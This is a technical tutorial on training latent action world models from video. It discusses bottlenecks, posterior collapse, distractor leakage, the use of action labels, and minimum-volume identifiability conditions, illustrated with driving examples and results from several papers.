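Models that learn latent actions from video rarely compute responsibilities with Bayes' rule. Instead, they train an inverse dynamics model f to infer the latent action z from two successive observations, and a forward model g to predict the second observation from the first and z:

z = f(o, o′) and ô′ = g(o, z), with the loss ‖o′ − ô′‖².

The inverse model receives the frame that the forward model has to predict, so it could copy that frame into z. Designers restrict z with a bottleneck to prevent this. *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (2026) describes a common one, vector quantisation, which replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. The opposite failure is posterior collapse, in which the forward model ignores z and predicts from o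 alone.

### An encoder in place of the responsibilities

The inverse model, or encoder, performs an approximate E-step. Let q(a|o,o′) be the probability it gives to latent action a. These models seldom use driver labels, so the gate is π(a|o). For any q,

log p(o′|o) ≥ Σₐ q(a|o,o′) log p(o′|o,a) − KL(q ‖ π).

The right-hand side is the variational bound. It is lower than the log-likelihood by KL(q ‖ r), where r denotes the responsibilities, so the bound is exact when the encoder outputs the responsibilities. If each component is a Gaussian with a fixed σ, the first term is −‖o′ − ô′‖²/2σ² plus a constant, so the squared-error loss above is the bound without its KL term.

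The KL term penalizes the information that z carries about the outcome. Averaged over the data, it equals that information in nats, plus a mismatch term that is zero when the gate equals the encoder's average output at o.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that posterior collapse occurs if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable at the fitted parameters, meaning that the data have the same probability whatever value the latent takes. One direction follows from the formula for the responsibilities, because if all the components give o′ the same density, that density cancels and rₐ = πₐ. Since the theorem concerns the exact posterior, a more accurate encoder can't by itself reverse the collapse once the forward model has stopped using the latent.

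### When the latent stops paying

Suppose the car ahead randomly widens or narrows the gap by 1 metre, and the driver either brakes, which widens it by half a metre, or accelerates, which narrows it by half a metre. The four possible total changes (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres) are equally likely. If an encoder sorts these outcomes into K equally common codes, its KL term is log K nats.

The table shows the negative of the bound, without constants. The three columns headed by a value of σ are for a forward model that predicts a single Gaussian. The last column is for one that can predict several peaks, each with a σ of 0.25 metres.

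| z encodes | Codes | Squared error | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25 | Several peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1.25 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 1.39 |
| the driver's action | 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 2.69 | 8.69 | 1.39 |
| the car ahead | 2 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 2.69 | 1.39 |
| both | 4 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

With a σ of 0.5 metres or less, a single Gaussian can't cover outcomes this far apart, so the model has to use z. At 0.5 metres, the loss is lowest when z encodes only the car ahead, which causes most of the error. At 0.25 metres, it is lowest when z encodes both the car ahead and the driver's action. Encoding the driver's action alone always gives a higher loss than encoding the car ahead alone. At a σ of 2 metres, errors add so little to the loss that it is lowest when the model ignores z. Increasing the weight β on the KL term has the same effect as increasing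 σ².

A forward model with several peaks can fit all four outcomes with or without z. Using z lowers the prediction loss, but the KL term rises by the same amount, so the total loss is the same in every row. An imperfect encoder makes ignoring z the better option. Suppose z encodes the driver's action, the encoder assigns it 90% probability each time, and the forward model treats z as 99% reliable. The mismatch KL(q ‖ r) adds 0.14 nats to the loss per transition, while ignoring z adds nothing. With driver labels in the gate, using z could lower the loss, but by at most the mutual information between driver and outcome, which was 0.020 nats for drivers X and Y.

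The scaling of the loss terms can penalize information in z more than intended. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) examines ACT, a robot policy that predicts 100 successive actions, each with 14 joint targets. Its 32-dimensional latent is meant to capture differences between human demonstrations. ACT's loss averages the prediction error over all 1,400 targets but sums the KL term over the 32 latent dimensions. In the trained models, the average error is about 0.090. With a β of 1, a latent that removed all of this error would lower the total loss only if it carried less than 0.09 nats. If the loss summed the errors instead, the limit would be 126 nats.

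Even without a KL term, a narrow latent encodes the largest changes. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, study a model with two linear networks. The next observation is the current one plus a change caused by the action and a change caused by noise. If neither change is correlated with the current observation, training amounts to principal component analysis on the sum of the two changes. A latent with d numbers then keeps the d directions with the largest variance, whether the action or noise caused them. If there is no noise and d is at least the dimension of the action, z captures the action completely. They also find that z captures less of the action when the demonstrators' actions are correlated with what they see, so more random behaviour makes better training data.

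### Pretrained video models

Models that use a codebook instead of a KL term don't have this tie, because using more codebook entries doesn't add to the loss. Without the KL term, the loss in the last column of the table would be 1.39 nats when z encodes nothing, 0.69 when it encodes the driver's action and zero when it encodes both. If such a model still collapses, the cause is the training dynamics rather than the objective.

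Training can stall here for the same reason it slows near duplicate components. The forward model is slow to learn to use z when z carries little information, and the encoder is slow to improve when the forward model makes little use of z. Meanwhile, a large video model can lower its loss in other ways.

When Wang and colleagues joined a new inverse model to a pretrained video generator, one code accounted for nearly all the usage. Each latent action in their model consists of two entries from a codebook of 32, giving 1,024 combinations. They also tried starting from an inverse model they had already trained, but codebook use deteriorated quickly and then recovered too slowly to be practical. There was no collapse when they started both networks from random weights.

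They suspect that the pretrained generator learns to ignore a random signal and predicts from its pretraining instead, which leaves the inverse model without useful gradients. The run from random weights fits this explanation, since an untrained generator cannot already predict well without the signal. The run with the trained inverse model shows that starting with an informative z is not enough either, because z lost its information before the generator's new layers had learned to use it.

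CoLA-World's remedy begins with a warm-up of 8,000 steps in which the generator's pretrained weights stay frozen. Only the inverse model, the codebook and the new layers learn, so the loss can fall only through the latent action z. The codebook stayed in use during the joint training that followed, which was generally more stable after longer warm-ups. The 8,000 steps apply to batches of 128 clips. Codebook use took 12,000 steps to reach a healthy level with batches of 96, and 15,000 steps with batches of 64.

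On five simulated robot tasks, planning with CoLA-World succeeded in 21.2% of attempts. Planning with a model trained in the usual two stages, first the inverse model and then the generator, succeeded in 7.7%, although that model trained for 60,000 steps and CoLA-World for 38,000. The two-stage model's codebook had seemed well used during training. But when Wang and colleagues trained a small network to translate real robot actions into codes, its codebook use fell to nearly 10% in the environment used for these tasks, and one code accounted for about half of that use. Checking codebook use during training is therefore not enough for a model that will later receive real actions.

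### Paired clips

Native LAM, the model in *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, uses one pretrained video network both to infer latent actions and to generate video. Extra tokens called registers condense a clip into a latent action, and the network regenerates the clip from its first frame and this latent action. In a first version, the network bypassed the registers within 2,000 training steps.

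The fix is to train on pairs of clips that share a first frame but differ in motion. The second clip comes from the same footage as the first, with its timing changed. It may hold the first frame, pause halfway, change speed or run backwards. If the network ignored z and had the same inputs for both clips, its best prediction would be the average of the two targets, and its squared error on each clip would be a quarter of the squared distance between the targets. Using z can remove this error.

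However, the inputs are identical only at the highest noise level. The network is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy frames into clean ones. Native LAM gives both clips the same noise, but at lower noise levels, the noisy frames show which clip is which.

The evidence that the pairs prevent collapse comes from comparing results on an example clip, in which a robot's left arm picks up a tissue. After 2,000 steps without pairs, the network moved the arm to a cup, whether z came from this clip or from a version in which the arm stayed motionless. After 2,000 steps with pairs, the network kept the arm motionless when z came from the motionless version, but moved it to the cup when z came from the original clip. By 13,000 steps with pairs, the arm's motion matched the source of z in both cases. The comparison doesn't include a model trained for 13,000 steps without pairs, so it doesn't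 show whether such a model would eventually use z.

Such pairs also don't separate the action from the rest of the scene. Pausing a driving video stops the driver's car and the car ahead, so a z that encodes the movement of both would satisfy the training objective.

### Conditions that guarantee a useful latent

Lachapelle proves that under certain conditions the latent action z must capture the action. The objective is the squared error plus β times the entropy of the encoder q(·|o,o′), so minimising it pushes the encoder to choose one latent action with certainty. The KL term in the variational bound pushes the encoder towards uncertainty instead. With equal gate weights and k latent actions, that term equals log k − H(q), so minimising it raises the entropy.

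Lachapelle sets three requirements for a useful encoder. It should assign a single latent action to each real action at each observation (determinism). This assignment should be the same at every observation (disentanglement), and different actions should get different latent actions (informativeness).

The theorem uses the assumptions given earlier, including that each action has a single outcome and that demonstrators take it in a connected region of states. It also requires the regions for any two actions to overlap. There can be more latent actions than real ones.

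The proof starts with determinism. Every action has one outcome, so the squared error and the entropy can both be zero, and zero entropy means the encoder's probabilities are all 0 or 1. Disentanglement follows because these probabilities are continuous and so can't jump between 0 and 1 within a connected region. For the last requirement, suppose braking and accelerating shared a latent action. In a situation where drivers do both, the forward model would have to predict two different outcomes from the same inputs, so the error couldn't be zero.

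Lachapelle also describes two ways the objective can fail. In one, the policy is deterministic, so the forward model can ignore z. For example, if a driver brakes exactly when the gap is under 20 metres, the model can predict the braking from the current frame alone. A strictly continuous forward model couldn't switch its prediction abruptly at 20 metres, but a large network can approximate the switch closely. The problem would disappear if drivers had different thresholds, because at 18 metres some would brake and others wouldn't.

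The second failure occurs when the latent action z is unrestricted. The encoder can then copy the next frame into z, which makes both the error and the entropy zero. Lachapelle's theorem rules this out by allowing only a finite number of latent actions.

In the example with the car ahead, the driver's action alone doesn't determine the outcome, so zero error requires four codes. The theorem then applies only if each of the four combinations of the two cars' behaviour counts as a separate action.

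Different controls can also have the same effect. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in a simulated block-moving task, at least two substantially different short sequences of actions led to the same outcome for 95% of the outcomes sampled. An encoder that sees only the outcome gives these sequences the same z. This doesn't harm prediction, but it prevents a planner from choosing the sequence that uses less energy.

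Ki and colleagues also took latent actions that were possible in one state and searched for physical actions that would produce the same latent actions in other states. In 73% of cases, they found none that came close enough. A planner that chooses the latent action z freely may therefore choose one the robot can't carry out.

### Tight and loose bottlenecks

The latent action can miss motion if its bottleneck is too tight, or leak information about the next frame if it is too loose. In the table, the codes of the best two-code model don't capture the driver's action, while those of the four-code model also capture what the car ahead does. A planner using the four-code model could choose the code for "the driver brakes and the car ahead speeds up" and predict that the gap will widen by 1.5 metres. But the planner controls only the brake, and braking widens the gap by half a metre on average.

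Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, in a linear model, the best-fitting z always contains information about changes the action didn't cause, as long as those changes affect every direction of the observation. The forward model can't predict these changes from o, so it can only get information about them from z.

They also tested for leakage in LAPA, a latent-action model, using robot videos and edited copies in which a different simulated robot makes the same movement. They inferred z from an original first frame and an edited second frame, then used the forward model to predict the next frame of the original video. If z contained only the movement, the prediction would show the original robot. Instead, it resembled the edited frame. Its match to the true next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in ordinary reconstruction, while its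 match to the edited frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than the model achieves on edited videos.

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, found less leakage with a different test. They joined unrelated videos, so a model could predict the first frame after a cut only by copying it through z. The prediction error at least doubled at the cuts for every model they tested, so none could copy a whole frame. The two results are compatible, since a latent may have room for a robot's appearance but not for an entirely new scene. The models also differ in that LAPA predicts pixels, while those of Garrido and colleagues predict the outputs of a frozen video encoder.

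Their main experiment compares three bottlenecks on a large collection of internet videos: vector quantisation, a penalty that makes most entries of z nearly zero, and Gaussian noise with a KL penalty. Changing the strength of the sparsity or KL penalty changed the prediction error widely. When the KL weight β was high, z became pure noise and the forward model performed as if it had no latent at all. Quantised models stayed close to that level even with larger codebooks. When a person walked into a scene, the quantised models predicted a blurred shape, whereas models with the best sparse and noisy latents captured the person.

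The loosest latents were harder to reuse. Garrido and colleagues inferred z from one video and applied it to a second, then inferred z again from the resulting video and applied it to the first. On videos of human activities, this round trip raised the error of noisy latents by 13% with a tight bottleneck and by 34% with a loose one. The loose bottleneck still gave the lower error after the round trip, 0.26 against 0.34 on a measure of perceptual difference.

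With a small network trained to translate known robot or navigation commands into z, predictions were best when the bottleneck had intermediate strength. But better predictions didn't always mean better planning, and the noisy latents that worked best for planning gave relatively poor predictions. These penalties also use the same β for every transition. No single value suits them all, because a parked car needs almost no information in z and a busy junction needs a lot. A fixed minimum on the information in z would have the same problem.

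Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, advise against quantisation for real-world video. They trained models on simulated robots, with and without distractors (moving backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes). Removing vector quantisation made the latent actions much better on clean video, but hardly helped with distractors. Switching to a newer kind of quantisation that doesn't suffer from codebook collapse brought no significant improvement, so collapse can't have been the only problem. They also warn that when noise explains the changes between frames more easily than the action does, a bottleneck may encourage the encoder to keep the noise.

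They therefore loosened the bottleneck by increasing z from 128 numbers to 8,192, which made the latent actions about 2.5 times as accurate. They reasoned, as in the bottom row of the table, that an encoder that can't tell action from noise should keep both, so that the action can be extracted later with a small labelled data set. Together with three other changes, the larger z improved accuracy eightfold. But robots trained on these latent actions did only slightly better than robots trained directly on the few available action labels.

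### A few true actions

Labels help more if the encoder learns from them during training. Nikulin and colleagues added a term that predicts the true action from the latent action z on about 2.5% of the data. With distractors present, this raised the robots' performance 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of what imitation achieves with every action labelled. The competing methods had the same labels, so the improvement came from using them earlier.

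In the driving example, suppose the loss also includes λ times the cross-entropy of predicting the driver's action from z. With a σ of 0.5 metres, encoding only the car ahead now gives a loss of 1.19 + 0.69λ nats, because z then carries no information about the driver's action. Encoding both the car and the action gives 1.39 nats, which is lower once λ exceeds about 0.28. Encoding only the action gives 2.69 nats, which is still never the lowest, so the labels put the action into z but don't remove the car ahead.

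Lee and colleagues derive a bound that explains when labels can remove such noise. Take two recordings of the same movement in different surroundings, with latents z and z̃ and labels y and ỹ that differ by at most η in squared distance. If a matrix W predicts the labels from the latents with an average squared error of L, then

E‖W(z − z̃)‖² ≤ 6L + 3η.

This follows from splitting W(z − z̃) into the two prediction errors and the difference between the labels. The squared length of a sum of three vectors is at most three times the sum of their squared lengths, which gives the bound 3L + 3L + 3η. Accurate label predictions therefore force z and z̃ to agree, but only in the directions that W uses. If the labels are two numbers, such as steering and pedal position, and z has 128 dimensions, at least 126 directions can still carry noise.

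Optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel, can replace action labels and has many more dimensions, but it would also include the movement of the car ahead. Lee and colleagues analyse another remedy with the same problem, in which z comes from one recording of a movement and the forward model has to predict another. This keeps the changes that both recordings share. It can remove differences between camera views or backgrounds, but if two cameras film the same road, the car ahead appears in both.

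In a small grid world with random pixels in one row, both action labels and paired recordings kept the noise out of z at every noise level tested. The ordinary model encoded more of the noise as it grew stronger.

When every transition is labelled with its action, learning to predict the action can prevent a related collapse. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains an encoder for observations together with a model that predicts the next encoding. If the encoder mapped every observation to the same vector, the prediction would be perfect but useless. A single extra loss term prevents this by penalizing errors in predicting the true action from two successive encodings. If the encodings were constant, the best prediction would be the average action, and its mean squared error would equal the variance of the actions. In a test with one dot that the actions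 moved and another that moved at random, the encoding kept the position of the first dot and discarded that of the second.

Several methods for robots now add labels or measurements from the robot while learning z. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang et al., 2026) names three of them. Native LAM also uses true actions, from two of its 46 video sources. It predicted robot movements with an average error of 0.25, against 0.37 for the best earlier latent-action model, but its developers have not yet measured how much of this improvement is due to the labels.

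For ordinary driving video, labels showing who is driving may be easier to get than pedal measurements. Schur points out that if a change is equally likely whoever is acting, it is natural to attribute it to the environment. If the car ahead speeds up equally often in front of every driver, but some drivers brake more than others, comparing drivers can separate the car ahead's behavior from the driver's braking. A two-code encoder would show the same code frequencies for all drivers if it had learned to encode the car ahead's behavior, but also if it had learned an action that every driver takes equally often.

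## Penalising the volume of the transitions

Many models fit the data from drivers X and Y exactly. Of these, Schur's criterion selects the one with the smallest det(TᵀT), whose components are the least spread out.

### The smallest enclosing simplex

We can picture each driver's outcome distribution as a point. In an exact fit, every point is a mixture of the components, so all the points lie inside the simplex whose corners are the components (a line segment for two components, a triangle for three). Many simplices enclose the same points, and the minimum-volume fit is the smallest of them. Strictly, det(TᵀT) is the squared volume that the components span together with the origin. But when P has rank k, that volume and the simplex's own volume change by the same factor from one exact fit to another.

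*Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to mathematical geology and to Craig's work in the 1990s on hyperspectral images, in which each pixel's spectrum is a blend of the spectra of materials such as water and soil. Schur calls the criterion conservative because it attributes to the actions only as much variation as is needed to explain the differences between demonstrators.

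A statistical argument also supports penalising the volume. Suppose each driver's policy is drawn uniformly at random. The driver's outcome distribution is then equally likely to be anywhere in the simplex, so its density is one divided by the simplex's volume inside the simplex and zero outside. As Li, Guo and Zeng (2026) note in *Scalable Minimum-Volume Simplex Estimation with Non-asymptotic Analysis*, the maximum-likelihood simplex is therefore the smallest one that contains every driver's outcome distribution. The ordinary mixture likelihood is no higher for a smaller simplex, because it treats each driver's policy as a free parameter.

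With two actions, the shortest segment runs between the two most extreme drivers. For X and Y, the criterion therefore selects the model in which each driver always takes the same action. If the actions were in fact deterministic, this model would badly underestimate the effect of switching actions, putting it at 20 percentage points instead of 100.

When there are two actions, the estimated effect of switching between them equals the true effect times the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which drivers take a given action. Drivers A, B and C brake 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, so the criterion multiplies the true effect of 60 points by 0.7 and returns 42 points. This is the smallest effect that any exact fit allows, so a planner could use it as a lower bound.

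### Schur's theorem

Schur proves that the criterion recovers the true T and Π, up to relabelling, if P has rank k and the policies are sufficiently scattered. In geometric terms, the second condition requires the blends of the drivers' policies to include the largest ball that fits inside the simplex of all possible policies. The ball consists of the policies x with

‖x‖² ≤ 1/(k − 1).

A further clause excludes borderline cases in which the blends contain the ball but a rotated simplex would enclose them equally well.

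The proof compares the truth with any other exact fit, TS and S⁻¹Π. Let A be S⁻¹. The columns of A sum to one, because the components and policies in both fits are probabilities, and AΠ has no negative entries. If the policies are sufficiently scattered, the second fact forces every row of A to have a length no greater than the sum of its entries. Hadamard's inequality states that a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the rows, so

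|det A| ≤ Πᵢ ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ Πᵢ (sum of rᵢ) ≤ 1,

where rᵢ is row i of A and Πᵢ denotes a product over the rows. The last step holds because the k row sums add up to k, and the product of nonnegative numbers with an average of one is at most one. So |det S| is at least 1, and the alternative's squared volume, det(S)² det(TᵀT), is at least as large as the true one. The two are equal only if A merely reorders the actions.

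This fails in the X and Y example. Suppose the true model has s = 0.25 and t = 0.20, and its drivers choose action 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The matrix A that turns these policies into pure ones has 1.75 on the diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere. Each row sums to 1 but has a length of 1.90, and the determinant is 2.5. The alternative model with pure policies therefore has a smaller volume than the true model, so the criterion ranks it above the truth.

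It matters that the columns of Π sum to one, not its rows. For finite observation spaces, Schur relies on an earlier theorem that scales each row to sum to one. Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026) show in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that this scaling can destroy the scattering condition. Their example can be read as five drivers choosing among three actions, with policies (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.4, 0, 0.6), (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). These policies are sufficiently scattered before the rows are scaled, but not after. Adding more drivers like the fifth makes the problem worse, so with row scaling an action usually becomes harder to identify the more often drivers take it. The proof sketched above works with columns throughout, and although Schur gives it for continuous observations, it also covers the finite case.

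### How different the demonstrators must be

With two actions, the ball fills the whole range of policies, so the condition holds only if one driver always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Lin and colleagues prove that the minimum-volume fit is correct in exactly this case. Penalising volume then has little advantage over the simpler method of reading the two components directly from the two most extreme drivers.

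With three actions, the requirement is milder because no driver has to be pure. Suppose six drivers each mix two actions, with the policies (a, 1 − a, 0) in every order. Lin and colleagues show that the minimum-volume fit is correct if a exceeds 2/3. Each driver must therefore clearly favour one action and avoid one of the other two entirely.

Here is what can happen below 2/3. Let each of three actions produce its own outcome 60% of the time and each of the other two outcomes 20% of the time, and let a be 0.6. The following components fit all six drivers exactly as well:

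| Component | Gap widens | Gap holds | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True action 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True action 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| True action 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| False action 1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| False action 2 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| False action 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

A driver who takes true action 1 with probability 0.6 and true action 2 with probability 0.4 appears in the false model as taking false action 2 with probability 0.25 and false action 3 with probability 0.75. Both give outcome probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. But det(TᵀT) is 0.026 for the true components and 0.010 for the false ones, so the criterion favours the false components because their determinant is smaller. With two actions, the criterion can only understate the difference between them, but with three it can replace actions that each favour one outcome with actions that each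 avoid one.

For k ≥ 4 actions, any a above 1/2 is enough if every ordered pair of actions has such a driver. This requires k(k − 1) drivers, which is 12 for four actions and 90 for ten. If every action has a driver who takes only that action, k drivers are enough.

The policies must also contain many exact zeros. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, note that each action needs at least k − 1 demonstrators who never take it. With ten actions, at least nine drivers must never brake at a given observation, at least nine must never accelerate there, and likewise for the other actions. If every driver brakes at least 1% of the time there, the condition fails, although the resulting error may be small. Schur's global result requires the condition at every observation. If it fails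 at some observations, the guarantee is lost only at those.

Nobody can check the condition directly on the true policies, because they are unknown. Even for known policies, finding the largest region of this kind inside their blends is NP-hard in general, as Lin and colleagues point out, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist for large problems.

### Continuous observations

When the outcomes are images or distances, a k × k matrix G of average kernel similarities takes the place of TᵀT:

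G_ab = E[κ(x, y)], with x drawn from component a and y from component b.

The kernel κ must be characteristic, meaning it distinguishes any two different distributions. An alternative exact fit then turns G into SᵀGS and multiplies its determinant by det(S)², just as before, so the same proof applies to any characteristic kernel. Schur's theorem for this case also assumes that a minimum-volume fit exists. One exists whenever the observation space is compact and the kernel is bounded and continuous.

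For training, Schur proposes adding λ times the following penalty to the loss L:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ log det(G(oᵢ) + εI),

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Schur does not report any experiments with this objective.

For Gaussian components and a Gaussian kernel of width h, G has a closed form. If the components predict a single number, with means μₐ and μ_b and variances σₐ² and σ_b², then

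G_ab = h / √v · exp(−(μₐ − μ_b)² / 2v), with v = h² + σₐ² + σ_b².

Suppose braking widens the gap by half a metre on average and accelerating narrows it by half a metre, each with a standard deviation of half a metre. With h = 1 metre, det G is 0.32. With h = 10 metres, it is 0.01, because the outcomes differ little on that scale. The choice of h therefore affects the penalty, although it doesn't affect the theorem. At h = 10 metres, the smaller eigenvalue of G is 0.005, only five times ε if ε is 0.001.

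A model can also lower this penalty by widening each action's distribution, without making the actions more alike. If h is 1 metre and both standard deviations double from 0.5 metres to 1 metre, log det G falls by 1.2 nats even though the means don't change. When λ is small, the likelihood keeps this effect small.

If G has no closed form, one can estimate it by drawing samples from each component and averaging the kernel over all pairs. Pairing a sample with itself gives a similarity of 1, which inflates the diagonal. With 100 samples per component, h = 1 and standard deviations of half a metre, this adds about 0.002 to each diagonal entry, so the effective ε is about 0.003 instead of 0.001.

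For a deterministic predictor, G_ab is the kernel between the two predicted outcomes. Schur also suggests computing G in a learned latent space, but the encoder can then lower the penalty by mapping all observations close together, which brings every kernel value close to 1 whatever the actions do. Another term in the loss has to prevent this.

The constant ε keeps the logarithm finite and lets the penalty distinguish between models when two actions have the same effect. In a parked car, braking and coasting have the same effect, so P has rank 2 at most and every exact fit of that rank has zero volume, even if its components are needlessly far apart. With a small positive ε, the penalty still measures the area that the components span in the two remaining dimensions. Barbarino and colleagues say no one has yet proved that this version recovers the truth in such cases.

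### How the penalty causes collapse

Once the fit no longer has to be exact, a model can trade accuracy for a smaller volume, and the volume is zero when all its components are identical.

For X and Y, G has the eigenvalues 1 and 4s². In the minimum-volume exact fit, s is 0.1, so the second eigenvalue is 0.04. When both components predict 50/50, it is zero. With ε = 0.001, collapse therefore lowers the penalty by

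log(0.041 / 0.001) ≈ 3.7 nats,

while the log-likelihood falls by only 0.020 nats per transition. The fully collapsed model beats the exact fit once λ exceeds 0.020/3.7, or about 0.005. More data do not help at a fixed λ, because both terms are averages over transitions.

Neither of these two models is usually the best, because the components can also collapse partially. The table gives the minimum of the penalised loss with unlimited data. The policies are pure in every row, so each forecast is also the effect of one action.

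| Volume weight λ | Gap widens for X | Gap widens for Y | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 19 |
| 0.0040 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15 |
| 0.0050 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 13 |
| 0.0055 | 51.4% | 48.6% | 3 |
| 0.0100 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 |

The difference between the components shrinks gradually up to about λ = 0.0054 and then drops abruptly. The derivative of the penalty with respect to s is 8s/(4s² + ε). It grows as the components approach each other, until it peaks at s = √ε/2, or 0.016. Once the components are fairly close, the penalty pulls them together more strongly than the likelihood pushes them apart.

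A smaller ε makes collapse more attractive. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the reward is 10.6 nats, and full collapse beats the exact fit once λ reaches 0.002. This threshold goes to zero as ε does. Raising ε to 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.06, but when ε is large compared with the eigenvalues of G, the penalty mostly measures their sum rather than their product. With three or more actions, the sum is no longer the quantity in Schur's theorem.

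The threshold also depends on how much the drivers differ, but the same λ applies to every observation. If X and Y differed by only 2 points at some observation, then with ε still at 0.001, a λ of 0.001 would reduce that difference to about a third of its true size. So a λ that does little harm where the drivers behave very differently can remove most of an action's effect where they behave similarly.

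Schur adds a second penalty, on degenerate policies, and warns that without it the model may reduce the volume by collapsing distinct actions or by learning nearly identical policies. The first follows directly from the calculation above. The second is less direct, because among exact fits a smaller transition volume makes the policies more distinct. But once the components are identical, the likelihood no longer depends on the policies, so nothing prevents the policies from becoming nearly identical.

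### Collapse in hyperspectral images

Vu Thanh and Gillis observed the same trade-off in real data. They minimised the squared reconstruction error plus λ log det(TᵀT + εI), where the columns of T are now the spectra of materials and each column of Π gives the proportions of the materials in one pixel. One of their images, Samson, consists mostly of water, soil and trees. Water reflects little light, so shrinking its spectrum reduces the volume while hardly affecting the reconstruction. The estimated spectrum of water contained 24 zeros with λ = 1 and 36 with λ = 50. It should have contained none, since water doesn't absorb all the light at any wavelength.

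On another image, Moffett, a weight of 1 improved the separation of materials and a weight of 10 improved it slightly more, though some land still appeared as water. At a weight of 50, a column of T became zero. These weights aren't comparable with those in the driving example, because the reconstruction error is on a different scale. ε was 1 for Samson and 0.1 for Moffett, so a large ε did not prevent the damage.

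Vu Thanh and Gillis also fitted Samson with six materials instead of three. By tuning λ and ε, they could make the penalty drive the three surplus spectra to zero. This is useful if one knows which spectra are surplus, but the penalty removes the spectra that contribute least to the fit, and in the three-material model it removed water. They propose maximising the volume of Π instead.

Each component of a transition model must sum to one, so the components can't vanish in this way and instead become copies of one another. With finitely many outcomes, an extremely large λ would make every component uniform, because the uniform distribution has the smallest possible length. In a driving model, the action most like water would be one that drivers rarely take or that they all take about equally often, since changing its predicted effect reduces the likelihood only slightly.

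### Choosing the weight

A small λ is enough to determine which exact fit scores best, because they all have the same likelihood. For X and Y, the penalty differs by 3.2 nats between the deterministic model and the one with pure policies. This difference still decides which of the two scores better at λ = 0.001, where the penalty causes a shrinkage of only one point out of 20.

Training is slow when the penalty's weight λ is small. Suppose training has reached the exact fit at s = t = 0.22, where runs that start from near-duplicates end up. With λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent on s and t then needs about 6,000 steps to reach the minimum-volume fit.

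It is better to add the penalty after the components have separated. Near s = t = 0, the likelihood makes small differences grow at rate 8Δ, which is 0.8 for X and Y, but the penalty shrinks s at rate 8λ/ε. With both λ and ε at 0.001, the growth rate falls to 0.08, and the differences take about 2,900 gradient steps to grow tenfold instead of 290. So a weight well below the collapse threshold can still keep the components together long enough to look like collapse.

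Li and colleagues derive limits on the weight for a related estimator, which minimises the log-volume of a simplex plus penalties on the data points outside it. Their guarantee requires the weight on the log-volume to be at most about 0.0225, so that the gain from shrinking the simplex can't outweigh the penalties for leaving points outside. They use 0.01 in their experiments. The limit depends on how they scale the other penalties, so it doesn't carry over to a mixture likelihood.

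Their analysis also shows why the weight can't be arbitrarily small. If the fit falls short of the ideal by η, the estimated volume can exceed the true one by a factor of up to exp(η/λ). The same reasoning applies to the penalised likelihood. Suppose the true model is the minimum-volume fit and training stops within 0.002 nats of its penalised loss. With λ = 0.001, det(G + εI) can still be about seven times (e²) too large. Training therefore has to bring the penalised loss well within λ of the true model's before the penalty constrains the volume tightly.

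Shrinkage depends on how steeply the loss from excluding data rises. For X and Y, this loss grows with the square of the forecast error, so the shrinkage is roughly proportional to λ when λ is small. In the setting of Li and colleagues, the points fill the simplex evenly and few lie near its faces, so by their rough calculation the loss grows only with the cube of the shrinkage. The shrinkage is then proportional to the square root of the weight, and cutting the weight a hundredfold reduces the shrinkage only tenfold. They also note that an earlier estimator, whose penalty levels off for points far outside the simplex, collapses inwards when there are many components.

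### Robustness to noise

In practice, we have only a noisy estimate of P, but until recently the theory covered only noiseless data. Barbarino and colleagues analyse the smallest-volume model whose error for every demonstrator is at most δ, the largest error in the data, with both errors measured as Euclidean distances. Their results do not cover a penalty with a fixed weight.

They need a stronger form of the scattering condition. The blends of the demonstrators' policies must contain every policy x with

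‖x‖ ≤ 1/p, for some p between 1 and √(k − 1).

At p = 1, every action has a pure demonstrator. As p approaches √(k − 1), the region shrinks to the ball in Schur's condition. With two actions, p can only be 1, so the theorem doesn't cover drivers A, B and C.

If δ is small enough, the largest error in any component is at most a constant times

‖T‖ · √(δ k^(7/2) p² / (σ_min q² min{q² − 1, 1})), with q² = k − p².

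Here ‖T‖ and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the true T. The error grows with the square root of the noise. Sampling noise falls as one over the square root of the number of transitions per driver, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many transitions.

The noise the theorem allows depends strongly on how pure the demonstrators are. With three actions and six drivers, it allows about seven times less noise at a = 0.8 than at a = 1, about 140 times less at a = 0.7, and none at a = 2/3. The allowed noise also shrinks as k^(9/2) grows, other things being equal. The constants are unknown, and Barbarino and colleagues don't know whether the bounds are tight, so one can't use the bounds to calculate how many recordings a driving model needs.

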